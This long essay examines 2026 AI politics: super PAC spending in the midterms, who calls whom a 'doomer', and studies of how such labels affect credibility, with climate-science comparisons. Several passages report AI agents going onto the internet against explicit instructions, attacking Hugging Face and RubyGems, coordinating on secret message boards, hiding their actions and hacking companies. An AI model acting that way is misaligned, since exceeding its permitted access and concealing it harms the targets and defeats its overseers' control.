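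One senior official gave a simpler reason for the administration's coolness. Anthropic's staff had raised the idea of Amodei meeting Trump some months before, and the White House discouraged it on the grounds that Trump would find him "a little too weird".

### Money and advertisements in the midterms

Both sides were also spending on the congressional elections of November 3, 2026, mainly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

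| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light regulation, and one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, at $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Anthropic, through a related nonprofit, and Amodei, who gave $1 million |
| Spending on the largest primary fight | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

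Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto had named "risk management" as an enemy, was now paying to elect people who agreed with him. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit in February 2026 and said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others shaped AI policy, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not allow the nonprofit to spend the gift on elections. Sacks was therefore right that Anthropic was trying to shape regulation, but the companies and investors on his side were also trying to shape it, and with more money. By April, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

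The networks disagreed less than the words "doomer" and "accelerationist" suggest. Both accepted some guardrails, including protections for children online, and they fought hardest over whether federal rules should replace state ones.

Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, about two-fifths of the $50.7 million they put into all the primaries. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is little evidence that voters opposed it.

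Some of the advertising did not mention AI. In Texas, a committee belonging to Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for the House. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and "Trump conservative", and that its closest reference to AI was his support for technology investment to "defeat China". He won his primary. Sacks and Trump had used the race with China as an argument alongside their labels, but the advertisement used it without the labels.

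The campaign's most memorable name-calling targeted a candidate backed by the AI industry rather than one of its critics. In South Carolina's Senate race, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, the most they spent on any competitive race in the general election, but she lost.

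### What the results showed

Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centers helped them and that groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. On the same day, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

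Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, as one would expect in a good year for Democrats, whatever voters thought about AI. Public First had also lost its own expensive fight over Bores.

Win rates can mislead in the other direction. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which supported the winner in about 92% of its races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its general election money on safe seats. By late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge interprets this as a retreat after the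 AI industry saw how unpopular it had become.

The votes on data centers are poor evidence of public concern about extinction, because a resident who votes against one may be worried about electricity bills and have no opinion on superintelligence. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign spending, thought the companies had underestimated public hostility both to data centers and to systems that "will automate jobs and maybe kill us all", so the different fears may have reinforced one another. The votes are still a problem for Sacks's theory that a few donors manufactured the public's distrust by talking about godlike AI, because such talk does not obviously explain opposition to data centers.

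### Party lines

Political leaders split along party lines over Trump's posts. Vance and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act. Basu observes that Trump had put a long-running argument about AI into the language of his other political fights. A supporter who already regarded the Russia investigation and climate change as hoaxes could tell which side to take on AI without looking at any evidence.

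The division was much weaker below that level. Curi and Caputo describe AI safety as a bipartisan concern. In *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, Hallas (2026) thought Trump's position would set him against Congress as well as the industry's leaders. Despite agreement that something should be done, Congress did not pass a law and appeared deadlocked in mid-September.

Some Democrats disliked the people warning about AI as much as Sacks did. One donor, who had invested in an AI company, told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and dangerous, and that their claims about AI safety are "bullshit". In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop a bill requiring AI companies to be more open. He refused, campaigned against the AI super PACs and won his race for the state senate in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds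 resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

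## Who gets called a doomer, and by whom

On September 15, 2026, the day after Trump's posts about the AI "hoax", the news agency AFP published a guide to the people fighting over AI. It ran in South Africa as eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026). AFP described two warring camps and a cautious middle:

| Camp | Whom AFP put in it |
|---|---|
| Doomers | Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
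| Accelerationists | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks, Jensen Huang, Yann LeCun, and Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator |
| Cautious middle | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon |

### Whom the map misplaces

AFP calls both Amodei and Yudkowsky doomers, even though a law that satisfied Yudkowsky would put Amodei out of business. Amodei's company builds some of the most advanced AI in the world, and Yudkowsky wants everyone to stop building it.

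OpenAI is placed between the doomers and the accelerationists, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the same 2023 statement on extinction as Amodei and in September 2026 joined his call to slow down. AFP described OpenAI as talking about AI's dangers while accelerating, and reported that people call Amodei a hypocrite for doing much the same. LeCun seems to be counted among the accelerationists because he dismisses warnings of extinction, though that is a view about the danger rather than about how fast companies should go.

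AFP had no camp for people who think AI is overrated and already doing harm, but the journalist Garrison Lovely includes them in his 2026 book *Obsolete* as "critics", alongside "worriers" and "accelerationists". According to Jacobin's review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), worriers and accelerationists both expect AI to become extremely powerful, while critics doubt that it can match people at most work. But worriers and critics both want to restrain the industry, and critics and accelerationists agree that hypothetical threats to human existence should not determine today's policy. A single scale from doomer to booster cannot show all of these overlaps.

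*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) draws finer distinctions, counting six groups in American politics, including separate ones for AI safety, AI ethics and two kinds of populist. Gage objects that a tracker of campaign money sorts committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", because those labels hide the factions behind them. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a dispute within the safety group itself, between people who want to persuade developers to stop advancing AI and people who want the most responsible developers to stay in the lead. A better model from Anthropic will alarm someone in the first camp but may please someone in the second.

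### Industry critics who say "doomer"

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are among the AI industry's best-known critics, and they use "doomer" as freely as Sacks does. Their 2025 book *The AI Con* calls doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin". They argue that both groups believe AI is inevitable, will be autonomous and powerful, and will turn out well if people handle it properly. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quoted the passage that September for readers frightened by the news. It called the alarm "ultimately the narrative of Big Tech" and put "whistleblower" in quotation marks.

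The description fits Amodei fairly well but Yudkowsky badly, since people do not usually campaign to stop something they consider inevitable. Two groups can also share a belief without sharing a fault.

Bender and Hanna also dispute the danger itself, calling the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin or even nonexistent. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, says their book presents AI as elaborate autocomplete, a "stochastic parrot" that pieces together patterns of words without understanding them. The doomers' warning would fail if this meant AI could never do very much, but whether AI understands a problem is a separate question from whether it can solve it. The reviewer of Lovely's book reports that a friend, a software engineer, now gives Anthropic's Claude difficult problems that have stumped his team for a while and gets impressive solutions within minutes.

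The British socialist writer Richard Seymour made a different case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He called the warnings "criti-hype", a word the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. In his view, someone who warns that AI could kill everyone is also telling the world that AI deserves a massive share of its resources. Seymour accepted the good faith of insiders such as Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. On X, however, Seymour had called the risk "100 percent bullshit" and "a PR game".

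Seymour also disputed the usual account of how the harm would come about, in which an AI picks up a goal its makers did not intend and so has reasons to hide its intentions, gather resources and avoid being switched off. He argued that a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does, as a convenient way for observers to describe its regular behavior. He thinks the argument for extinction starts from this harmless way of talking but then treats the goals as real causes that can produce further goals.

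His objection addresses the right subject, but it doesn't fully support his conclusion, for the same reason as Andreessen's point that AI has no desires. The danger depends on whether a system acts as if it were pursuing a goal through many steps, including steps nobody asked for. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face that summer acted this way. According to Phillips, they went onto the internet against explicit instructions and tried to hide what they had done.

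The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* had already made the charge of salesmanship, pointing out that companies like Anthropic warn of grave risks and then raise tens of billions of dollars. The writer Cal Newport called such warnings "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist.

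The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) drew a different lesson from a similar joke, about a company selling microwave ovens that paralyze their owners. He argues in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* that nobody buys a product on such terms. His argument doesn't quite refute Seymour's, because customers and investors want different things, and an investor might pay a great deal for a share in a machine that frightens everyone else.

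In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. In 1962, Rachel Carson's critics told readers to ignore her because she was not one of the leading experts. If people should also discount the experts because of where they work, hardly anyone is left who could give a warning. The failed predictions are a better argument, provided the new predictions rest on the same error.

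Gary Marcus, another longtime critic of the industry, applies the word "doomer" to people who say human-level AI is close. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he complains that they spent years warning about uncontrollable machines without considering what the American government would do once it believed the technology was "the hinge of history". Amodei later refused to let his AI be used for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in control, and the government turned to Altman instead. Marcus is criticizing a side effect of the warning, which could be serious even if the warning is correct.

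### The *Politico* headline

After the midterm elections, in which voters turned against data centers, *Politico* ran a headline crediting "AI doomers" with the victory. In *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, the journalism critic Jeff Jarvis (2026) rightly objected that the story's own subheading listed the winners as "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates". The label doesn't fit parents who worry about chatbots or residents who worry about their electricity bills, because they have not predicted the end of the world.

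Jarvis then turned the label around, writing that the real doomers are the "AI cultists" who claim that their own technology could doom humanity and that they should therefore control it. This is an unkind description of what some company heads have argued. But it hardly fits Yudkowsky, whom Jarvis calls the primary prophet of doomerism, since by Jarvis's own account Yudkowsky wants all AI stopped until people are ready for it.

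Much of the glossary is about these people's associations. It cites Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud, racist emails by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and a 2010 blog post in which Amodei judged an adult's death two or three times worse than an infant's. Jarvis sees a link between that post and eugenics. The memo on effective altruism that circulated in Trump's White House also used Bankman-Fried against Amodei, although its author and Jarvis would agree on little else.

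### Left-wing writers who take the risk seriously

Leigh Phillips answered Seymour in the same magazine a day later. Phillips conceded that the suspicion of hype was reasonable after the fuss over cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and that earlier alarms had come to nothing, including one about a particle collider swallowing the earth. But Phillips argued that people should examine the evidence each time, however tired they are of alarms, because a wolf does come in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

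Phillips also pointed to people who warn about AI without owning any of it. One is Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who is worried about the systems that banks run on. Such warnings weaken the sales-pitch theory as a general explanation. But Bailey was not predicting extinction, so his warning supports only the claim that advanced AI is dangerous. Phillips makes the same distinction, arguing that a reader can doubt the extinction story and still think the skeptics have underestimated the danger.

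Lovely had been making a similar argument since January 2024, when he wrote a cover story for *Jacobin*. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he explains that people who worry about extinction mostly fear an AI that treats people as an obstacle, not one that turns evil. He borrows Stephen Hawking's example of an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. Seymour's phrase "malevolent AI superintelligence" does not cover this version of the warning.

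Lovely also complained that the left was not seriously engaging with AI and was giving up its chance to shape the technology. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* makes the same complaint and quotes Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, as saying the left had "completely abdicated". Seymour's article is some evidence against this, since he engaged with the argument before rejecting it.

In his book Lovely calls himself a "reformer", a fourth position. He argues that chatbots encourage teenagers to kill themselves because of competition between companies, concentrated power and a lack of accountability, and that if a future AI escaped control, it would be for the same reasons. If he is right, critics and worriers do not have to choose between present and future harms, because some of the same rules would help with both. They would still disagree about a ban on superintelligence, such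 as the one Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed that September, because critics who think superintelligence is a fantasy have little reason to work for a ban.

### Names for the other side

People who promote AI or play down its risks have labels too. "Booster" is the mildest, and "AI bro" is common online. "Cultist" is used for people who warn about AI and for people who build it. Andreessen's allies call the first group a doomsday "cult", and Jarvis calls the second group cultists. Both uses could apply to Amodei, who builds AI and warns about it.

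"AI risk denier" is a more serious charge. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) supports it with a list of incidents. Some 1,200 OpenAI agents had planned the attack on Hugging Face on secret message boards they had built. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta disclosed one such case. OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a widely used code repository, where researchers said the agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages. OpenAI called those actions "benign". Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

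A denier refuses to accept what the evidence has established. The word would suit someone who said these break-ins never happened, but not someone who accepts that they did and still doubts that AI will kill everyone. The claim that it will is a forecast, and Cotra's percentage is her impression of how much progress toward that outcome the incident represented.

Some of the supposed deniers dispute how to describe the incidents. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes the Hugging Face attack as a failure of corporate security that people have recast as the unpredictable behavior of a machine. OpenAI was responsible for its own test environment, but weak barriers explain only how the agents got out, not why they tried to after OpenAI had told them to stay off the internet.

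### "Moral panic"

Luccioni and LaCroix describe the fear of AI as a "moral panic", a term from sociology. In Stanley Cohen's account, the press exaggerates a minor incident, public figures condemn the people involved as a threat to society, and the authorities bring in controls that outlast the panic. The blame usually falls on an unpopular group, whom Cohen called "folk devils".

They think AI differs in two ways. The people spreading the alarm include the heads of the companies that make it, and the folk devil is an imaginary, all-powerful version of it. They argue that the alarm helps these companies by making AI look powerful and drawing attention away from energy use, surveillance and working conditions. They add that costly licensing rules could shut out smaller rivals. Sacks, the president's adviser, had accused Anthropic of wanting exactly that, so he and critics on the left shared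 a theory of the companies' motives.

If a moral panic is defined as outrage that far exceeds the objective harm, calling the alarm a panic assumes that the danger is small, which is what the two sides dispute. Bentham called such labels "question-begging appellatives". The label also fits some alarms better than others. Luccioni and LaCroix regard much of the anger about data centers as justified, and their paper is more convincing when they ask what people mean by "AI". Protesters may mean a chatbot, a surveillance camera or a robot from a film, and evidence about one of these is little help in judging the others.

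*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses "panic" more bluntly. It calls the fear of AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong", and begins the series with a 1964 forecast of famine. The series leaves out Rachel Carson's warning about birds, which proved right. Any such series will contain only false alarms, because people stop calling an alarm a panic once it proves right.

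### What people disagree about

"Doomer", "cultist" and "booster" imply that people differ in temperament, faith or greed. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined the reasons people give. They took the first 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview program, and used several language models to break down each guest's statements about AI into conclusions and premises. They sorted the premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and values.

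On extinction and similar risks, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. In 82% of these, the two conclusions were inconsistent. The models were then used to search for the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were settled. They did the same for arguments about jobs.

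The table compares each kind of premise's share of root disagreements with the share expected if people disagreed about each kind in proportion to how often they used it. It omits definitions.

| Kind of premise | Extinction: actual | Extinction: expected | Jobs: actual | Jobs: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
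| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever would be like writing the most complex program in history without a single bug, and that people would get no second chance after a failure. Calling LeCun a booster and Yampolskiy a doomer leaves out both what they agree on and why they disagree, and it doesn't help anyone find out how gradually AI will improve.

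Values mattered more in a third debate, over AI companions, where the guests also disagreed about whether a friendship with a machine counts as real. But that sample was small, and the difference could be due to chance.

The study has limits. One host chose all the guests. Most of the pairs never spoke to each other, and might have found more to agree on if they had. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they checked only what the guests had said, not how the models classified their disagreements. The recordings end in March 2026, before the summer's break-ins. Koçak and colleagues do cite independent support from an earlier project in which experts with opposing views spent months working through their differences. Those experts hardly converged, but they too differed mainly over forecasts and causes.

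Survey results also fit poorly with the idea of two opposed camps. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, so at least half of those who answered put it at 5% or more. Depending on how strictly "doomer" is defined, the term could cover anything from very few researchers to a large part of the profession.

### Hostile posts on Reddit

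Online arguments about AI are often about the people on the other side. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, dating from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2026. Fifteen of the communities opposed AI, four supported it, two hosted debates between the sides, and four were large general AI forums.

A post counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. Strong criticism of a company did not count unless it became insulting. Three researchers labeled 766 posts by hand, and a language model whose labels agreed well with theirs labeled the roughly 336,000 posts that remained after cleaning.

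| Communities | Toxic posts | Most common target |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 35.6% | People who oppose AI (67.2% of toxic posts) |
| Anti-AI | 29.1% | People who support AI (46.5%) |
| Debate between the sides | 24.7% | Both sides about equally |
| General | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

The difference in hostility between the pro-AI and anti-AI communities is not statistically significant, so the figures do not show that either side is ruder. All of these communities are much more hostile than the general forums, where people discuss AI without having first joined a side, and that difference is significant. Hostility in the general forums is aimed mostly at the technology and the companies. Major events such as the release of a new image generator brought many more posts but hardly changed the proportion that were toxic.

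These figures are of little use for understanding the argument over extinction. Several of the largest communities are about AI-generated art, where artists may be angry about losing work and hobbyists about being called thieves. Zhang and colleagues also left out the comments under each post and did not count names like "AI bro" separately from other insults. People who join a forum devoted to attacking or defending AI are also unlikely to be typical of the public.

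## What studies show about the effect of labels

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the word "doomer", "Luddite" or "alarmist" itself. An easy way to run one would be to give two groups the waterworks engineer's memo about the chlorine sensor, with a note calling her an engineer for one group and a Luddite for the other. If the second group thought an overdose less likely, the word must have made the difference, since everything else they read was the same. Researchers have run similar experiments on other labels and on personal attacks, and some of those labels and attacks did far more damage than others.

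### Attacks on a scientist's motives and competence

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) asked 439 American college students, and then 199 American adults, to rate scientific claims they were unlikely to have seen before. In one, a Dr. Martinez said that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Each person rated twelve claims on a six-point scale, from strongly in favor to strongly opposed. Six claims stood alone, and each of the other six came with a different kind of criticism, one sentence long. The table shows how many points each kind of criticism lowered support for a claim on average.

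| What the sentence said | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist made up data in this research | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The scientist made up data in earlier research | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial interest in the result | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
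| Other researchers consider the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

The first four criticisms had moderate effects, about 0.4 to 0.65 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's ratings varied). The differences among those four could be due to chance. Neither attack on competence had a statistically significant effect, though "sloppy" may have had a small one.

People lowered their ratings about as much on learning that Martinez was a paid consultant for the powder's maker as on learning that he had no control group. Barnes and colleagues had expected a flaw in the research to lower ratings more than a fact about the researcher. The participants seem to have given the payment too much weight, or the missing control group too little. Without non-users for comparison, a study of the powder's users is very weak evidence about cancer, whoever paid for it, while a consultant's study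 may be sound. It is still sensible to be warier of a paid consultant, especially for a reader who cannot check the study.

One explanation from Barnes and colleagues is that trust depends on a person's ability, goodwill and integrity, and that doubts about ability do the least harm. If that holds outside the laboratory, accusing Anthropic of wanting rules that would crush its rivals should hurt the credibility of its warnings more than calling its staff Luddites. Likewise, the rumor that Rachel Carson was a communist should have hurt her credibility more than her lack of a doctorate.

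Real disputes differ from the experiment, though. The participants read specific statements that nobody contradicted, and the findings of fraud came from official investigators. Calling someone a "doomer" states no such specific fact, and people usually hear the word from someone whose side they already know. Many of these people already have an opinion about AI, but no participant had one about the foot powder. In a blog post on the results, Barnes and his coauthors said they would like to see the same effect in studies with different materials and methods.

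### "Conspiracy theory"

Several scholars had argued that calling a suspicion a "conspiracy theory" discredits it regardless of the evidence. In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016), the psychologist Michael Wood found that nobody had tested this claim and ran two experiments, expecting to confirm it.

In the first experiment, 150 Americans rated how likely claims were on a scale of 1 to 5. Fifteen claims were speculative, and five described things that had happened, such as government mind-control experiments on citizens who had not consented. Some people saw each claim called an "idea", and others saw it called a "conspiracy theory". The speculative claims averaged 2.46 with either label. The true ones averaged 3.23 as ideas and 3.34 as conspiracy theories, a difference that could easily be chance.

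Participants in the first experiment might already have made up their minds, so Wood invented a scandal for the second. In a mock news story, Canada's governing party denied having misused public money to fund its reelection campaign. The headline referred to "corruption allegations" for about half of the 802 American readers and to "conspiracy theories" for the rest. Readers rated how believable the accusations were on a seven-point scale, and the average was 4.89 for "corruption allegations" and 4.81 for "conspiracy theories". The difference was about 0.07 of a standard deviation and not statistically significant. Given the size of the sample, the result makes it unlikely that the "conspiracy theories" label lowered believability by more than about a quarter of a point.

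The readers were probably more liberal than the country as a whole, and the accused party was conservative, so some may have wanted to believe the story whatever the headline called it. Wood doubted that this explained the result. One of the other possible explanations he mentioned was that the readers answered anonymously, and people might reject a "conspiracy theory" more readily when their peers are judging them. "Corruption allegations" is also not a neutral phrase, and a more neutral headline might have given a different comparison.

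A team led by the psychologist Karen Douglas followed this up with four studies in *Is the label ‘conspiracy theory’ a cause or a consequence of disbelief*. The first, with 170 people, again found no evidence that the label lowers belief. The team proposed instead that people call an idea a conspiracy theory because they already find it hard to believe, according to PsyPost's *Psychology study explores how labeling an idea a conspiracy theory impacts its* (2022). If "doomer" works similarly, its popularity may be a sign of who already rejects the warning rather than evidence that the word persuaded them.

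The question is still open. *Does the Phrase “Conspiracy Theory” Matter?* (2024) complains that researchers have increasingly treated Wood's one paper as definitive.

Wood's result is also an uncertain guide to the effect of "doomer", because "conspiracy theory" describes a claim and "doomer" describes a person. He points out that films and games make conspiracies exciting but usually portray the people who believe in them as paranoid and antisocial. He suggests that the label may therefore lower people's opinion of the theorist without changing their opinion of the theory. If "doomer" has a similar effect, an AI researcher's warning could remain as believable as before while she lost influence. For example, a legislator who thinks of her as a crank may not invite her to testify.

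### Stereotypes of activists

Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues (2013), in *The ironic impact of activists*, studied why people often fail to support social changes they agree are needed. They suspected that many people dislike activists. In preliminary surveys, Americans rated the typical feminist and the typical environmentalist as more militant, more eccentric and less personable than the typical American.

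The researchers then had undergraduates read one of three profiles of a feminist, quoted by the website Priceonomics. One profile described a feminist who organized rallies to pressure chief executives and politicians into resigning, another described one who organized social events at clubs to raise money, and the third did not mention activism. All the students then read the same article about women's rights, supposedly by the person in their profile. Those who thought the rally organizer had written it were less inclined to change their attitudes or take action.

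Jarrett (2014), in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists*, describes a similar result among 140 Americans recruited online. They were less persuaded by the arguments of a typical environmental activist, partly because they saw him as militant and eccentric and partly because they did not want to associate with him.

The article stayed the same, so this is close to the experiment with the engineer's memo. But the profiles also described different conduct, and a reader with no stereotype of feminists might still object to forcing people to resign. In their last study, Bashir and colleagues avoided this problem by describing the activists only as "typical" or "atypical". People still preferred to keep their distance from the typical ones. This is good evidence that a single word can make people less willing to associate with someone, but it doesn't show that the word makes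 them less likely to believe her.

*Do Words Matter?* (Testori, 2026) measured donations of real money instead of stated intentions to help a cause. In the larger of its two experiments, 1,907 people read news-style descriptions of climate activists and then decided whether to give part of what they had just earned to a climate charity. Those who read negative descriptions gave slightly less than those who read neutral ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

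The effect of a stereotype also depends on the group and the audience. Burrows, Selvanathan and Lickel point out that stereotypes of activists vary and can be positive. In a Dutch experiment, De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem found that the same protest action won more public support when the protesters were critics of environmental policy than when they were environmentalists. Bashir told Priceonomics that her results would probably have been different in the 1960s, when being a peace-loving hippie was fashionable. By the same reasoning, "Luddite" should do little damage among people who have adopted the name.

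### Climate forecasts and the fear of crying wolf

People who expect to be called alarmists may tone down their warnings, and an experiment on readers would miss this effect. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), argued that climate scientists understate their warnings. Skeptics had long accused these scientists of exaggerating to win attention and funding. In response, Brysse and colleagues gathered studies that compared forecasts with what happened. Most of the forecasts came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate research.

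| IPCC forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| First report, on temperature | The world warmed less than forecast |
| First report, on sea level | The sea rose less than the middle forecast |
| 2001 report, on temperature | Warming of 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990, in the upper part of the forecast range |
| 2001 report, on sea level: a rise of less than 2 mm a year | A rise of 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
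| Models in the 2007 report, on summer sea ice in the Arctic | A much faster retreat, to well below the worst case |

After the first report, the forecasts were mostly about right or too low. The IPCC had also left out the greenhouse gases that melting permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, and so demand more evidence for an alarming result than for a reassuring one.

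They describe one case in which scientists were criticized for a warning that did not come true. In February 1992 NASA announced that a large hole could open in the Arctic ozone layer that spring. Its measurements of ozone-destroying chemicals were sound, but late winter was warmer than expected and no hole formed. A *Washington Times* editorial called the announcement "the cry of the apocalyptic", and a scientist at another government agency spoke of "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had a complete story. In the winter of 2010 to 2011, an Arctic hole did form, comparable to some of those over Antarctica.

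Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told researchers that scientists' best guesses about climate change were often worse than what they wrote in their reports. He thought they feared nobody would listen if they cried wolf too often. Another scientist, Neil Harris, said that industry had "absolutely vilified" the lead author of a chapter in the IPCC's 1995 report, and that this had made later authors more cautious.

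These interviews are the most direct evidence that attacks silence people, but they are two scientists' impressions of their colleagues. Brysse and colleagues think accusations of alarmism are only a contributing cause of scientists' caution. The IPCC draws on scientists from all over the world, while the attacks were concentrated in the United States. The researchers also found similar caution where politics played no part, among geologists who resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs.

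A low forecast can also have a technical explanation. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 meters by 2100. It left out any future acceleration of the ice flowing off Antarctica and Greenland because its models could not calculate it reliably. Several scientists soon published higher estimates, up to 2 meters. Brysse and colleagues consider the omission the least alarming choice, while several scientists who wrote the report defended it as the best judgment possible at the time.

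In the RealClimate blog post *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the climate scientist Gavin (2019) called the evidence for this tendency "weak tea". He thought the examples showed that scientists prefer what they can calculate, not that they fear drama. He named researchers who had predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve, and said he had criticized them because their forecast had no physical basis. He had himself made dramatic predictions about Arctic ozone in 2005.

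Gavin also noticed that the theory is hard to disprove, since a reticent scientist will not admit to being one. It lets people dismiss any expert who doubts a catastrophe they believe in by saying he is holding back. Used this way, "reticent" discredits an expert in advance as effectively as "alarmist" does.

A commenter signing as "stefan", who wrote as a fellow scientist, agreed with most of the post but thought Gavin had dismissed reticence too quickly. He considered dramatic predictions the exception, because a scientist who makes one risks ridicule from colleagues, public attacks and a loss of credibility. He added that consensus reports tend toward what many scientists can accept.

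The record since 2001 gives good reason to doubt that the IPCC exaggerates, though it covers only forecasts that someone went back to check. It is much weaker evidence that name-calling made the forecasts low. Showing that would require comparing scientists who were attacked with similar scientists who were not. The same problem arises with AI. Hundreds of people signed the 2023 statement on extinction despite the risk of being called doomers, but there is no list of people who agreed with it and kept quiet.

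### "Alarmist" and "denier"

According to Brysse and colleagues, accusations of alarmism became more frequent after the IPCC's 2007 report, even as the evidence for human-caused warming grew. Some skeptics called global warming a "hoax" years before Trump used the word about AI. In 2008 the climatologist James Risbey tested the charge of alarmism by comparing words such as "catastrophic", "urgent" and "irreversible" in writing about climate change with the findings they described. He judged the language reasonable.

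People on the other side call their opponents "deniers" or "denialists". *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress*, which covers research on climate scientists' mental health, reports that criticism from the media, politicians and "denialists" has been "relentless", and that scientists cope through dark humor. One Australian politician allegedly called climate change a "semi-religious belief". The review attributes the attacks largely to people and companies protecting their own interests. Many of the attackers may have that motive, but the word "denialist" makes it easy to assume the same of a critic who accepts that people are warming the planet but disputes one forecast.

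None of these studies measured whether being called an alarmist or a denier makes people more certain of their opinions. The nearest evidence comes from earlier research by Wood and Douglas on online arguments about the attacks of September 11, 2001. Commenters argued hard against the label "conspiracy theory" when others applied it to their views, and very few used it for those views themselves. They resented the label, but that doesn't show it made them more certain.

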